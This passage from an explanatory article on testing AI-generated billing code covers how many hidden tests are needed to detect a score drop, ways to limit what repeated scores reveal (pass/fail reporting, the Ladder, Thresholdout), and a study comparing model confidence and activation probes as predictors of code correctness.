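| Moves charges made exactly at midnight to the day before | No | Passed | Add charges at midnight |
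| Treats charges with the same time and amount as duplicates | No | Passed | Add such charges with different IDs |

The midnight fault went undetected because the program records times to the millisecond. Among 2 million charges at random times, the chance that any falls exactly on midnight is only about 2%. The recorded files had none, and they could not have shown that the company plans to sell subscriptions that renew at midnight.

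### How many tests to run

How many tests does it take to detect a ten-point drop? If a function must pass every test, the answer is 29, from the earlier formula for clean runs. A rule that allows some failures needs more. To tell a true pass rate of p₁ from a required rate of p₀, the usual approximation is

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]².

The constant 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Comparing two measured scores, such as a public score and a held-out score, takes more tests because both are uncertain.

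| Drop | Tests, against a fixed standard | Tests in each set, between two measured scores |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 44 | 111 |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 157 |
| 55% to 45% | 154 | 309 |

These numbers are for independent tests, and a thousand charges in one file don't count as a thousand independent tests. The numbers also apply separately to each group whose score matters. The 30 clock-change files are just enough to catch a function that fails on 10% of clock changes, and the 200 ordinary files don't help catch it.

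### Limiting what repeated scores reveal

If the function fails, its author will want to fix it and try again. The simplest way to protect the hidden tests is to report only "pass" or "fail". If the author has up to ten attempts and stops at the first pass, the only feedback before then is that each attempt failed, so the tests cannot influence the code in any other way. Dividing the 5% risk of error among the ten attempts, as with the thousand sorting functions, raises the number of tests needed from 29 to 51. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies the same principle in SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions about the hidden data.

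The Ladder (Blum and Hardt, 2015) suits a program that improves gradually. It reports a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set step, and it rounds the score to the nearest multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of two points, if three successive versions score 90%, 91.3% and 92.6%, the Ladder reports 90%, 90% and 92%. The program's author therefore can't learn from small changes in the score, many of which are luck.

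Blum and Hardt tested their scoring method, the Ladder, with an attack on a contest with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each answer. With ordinary scoring on 4,000 answers, the vote appeared much better than chance although it had no predictive value. With the Ladder, the reported error stayed close to chance. The Ladder also gave nearly the same rankings as the original scores on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest.

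The Ladder's formal guarantee requires far more tests than most software has. Blum and Hardt's formula requires over 40,000 tests for 95% confidence with 100 submissions, a step of five points and a further error of at most five points. With a few hundred tests, the Ladder still reveals less than exact scores would, but the formula gives no useful limit on the error.

The reusable holdout gives the author more information when the public score is misleading. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, describe a version called Thresholdout:

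1. Compare the public score with the held-out score.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, plus some random noise, report the public score.
3. Otherwise, report the held-out score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers built a classifier for random labels, so its true accuracy could only be 50%. They used the held-out data to choose 500 variables for it, and it then scored over 63% on those same data. Thresholdout, a method for reusing held-out data, prevented this overfitting. According to Hardt, the number of times a held-out set can be used with this method grows roughly with the square of the set's size, so doubling the set allows about four times as many uses.

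Thresholdout is a poor fit for the billing check, where the held-out tests are deliberately harder than the public ones. The two scores would often differ by more than the threshold, and the budget would soon run out. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" works better here.

An author usually needs to know more than that to fix a fault. Once the evaluator explains a failure, the test behind it is public and should be replaced, preferably with one that checks the same requirement in a different way. The evaluator should retire the whole set after the planned number of attempts, or if the tests may have entered a model's training data. The set also needs updating when the company's business changes, as with the midnight subscriptions. Retired tests can join the public suite to catch old faults that return.

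### Signals from inside the model

Running a check like this for every generated function would take a lot of work. Signals from the model that wrote the code may be an easier way to find the functions that are likely to be wrong. Campos, Klassert and Ulges compared several such signals in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (November 2026), using two open-weight models that judged their own programs.

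One signal is confidence, the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether a program is correct. Another is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity. The table shows how well each predicted whether a program would pass its tests, first in the programming language of the probe's training data and then in a different one. Each value is the chance that a correct program scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

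| Model | Signal | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |

Confidence hardly changed, while the probe lost much or all of its advantage. For Qwen3-Coder, most of the probe's drop on a new benchmark came from the new tasks being harder to predict. A probe trained on contest problems scored 0.844 on similar problems and 0.656 on practical programming tasks, but a probe trained on the practical tasks scored only 0.688 on them.

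The researchers also tried to predict when the model's own yes-or-no verdict was right. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to the part of the model's internal activity that controls the verdict transferred best to a new language. Its score fell from 0.758 to 0.728, while the ordinary probe's fell from 0.761 to 0.668. The restricted probe had no clear advantage with gpt-oss, and none of the methods worked reliably for both models when the benchmark changed.

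Most of these signals reflect how hard the problem is. A Qwen3-Coder probe given only the problem scored 0.891, about the same as one given the finished program (0.886). Every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 when comparing programs for the same problem in a new language.

A company with hundreds of generated functions could therefore use the model's confidence to decide which to check first. That confidence would be much less useful for choosing among ten versions of `daily_totals`, and high confidence would not justify skipping the clock-change tests.
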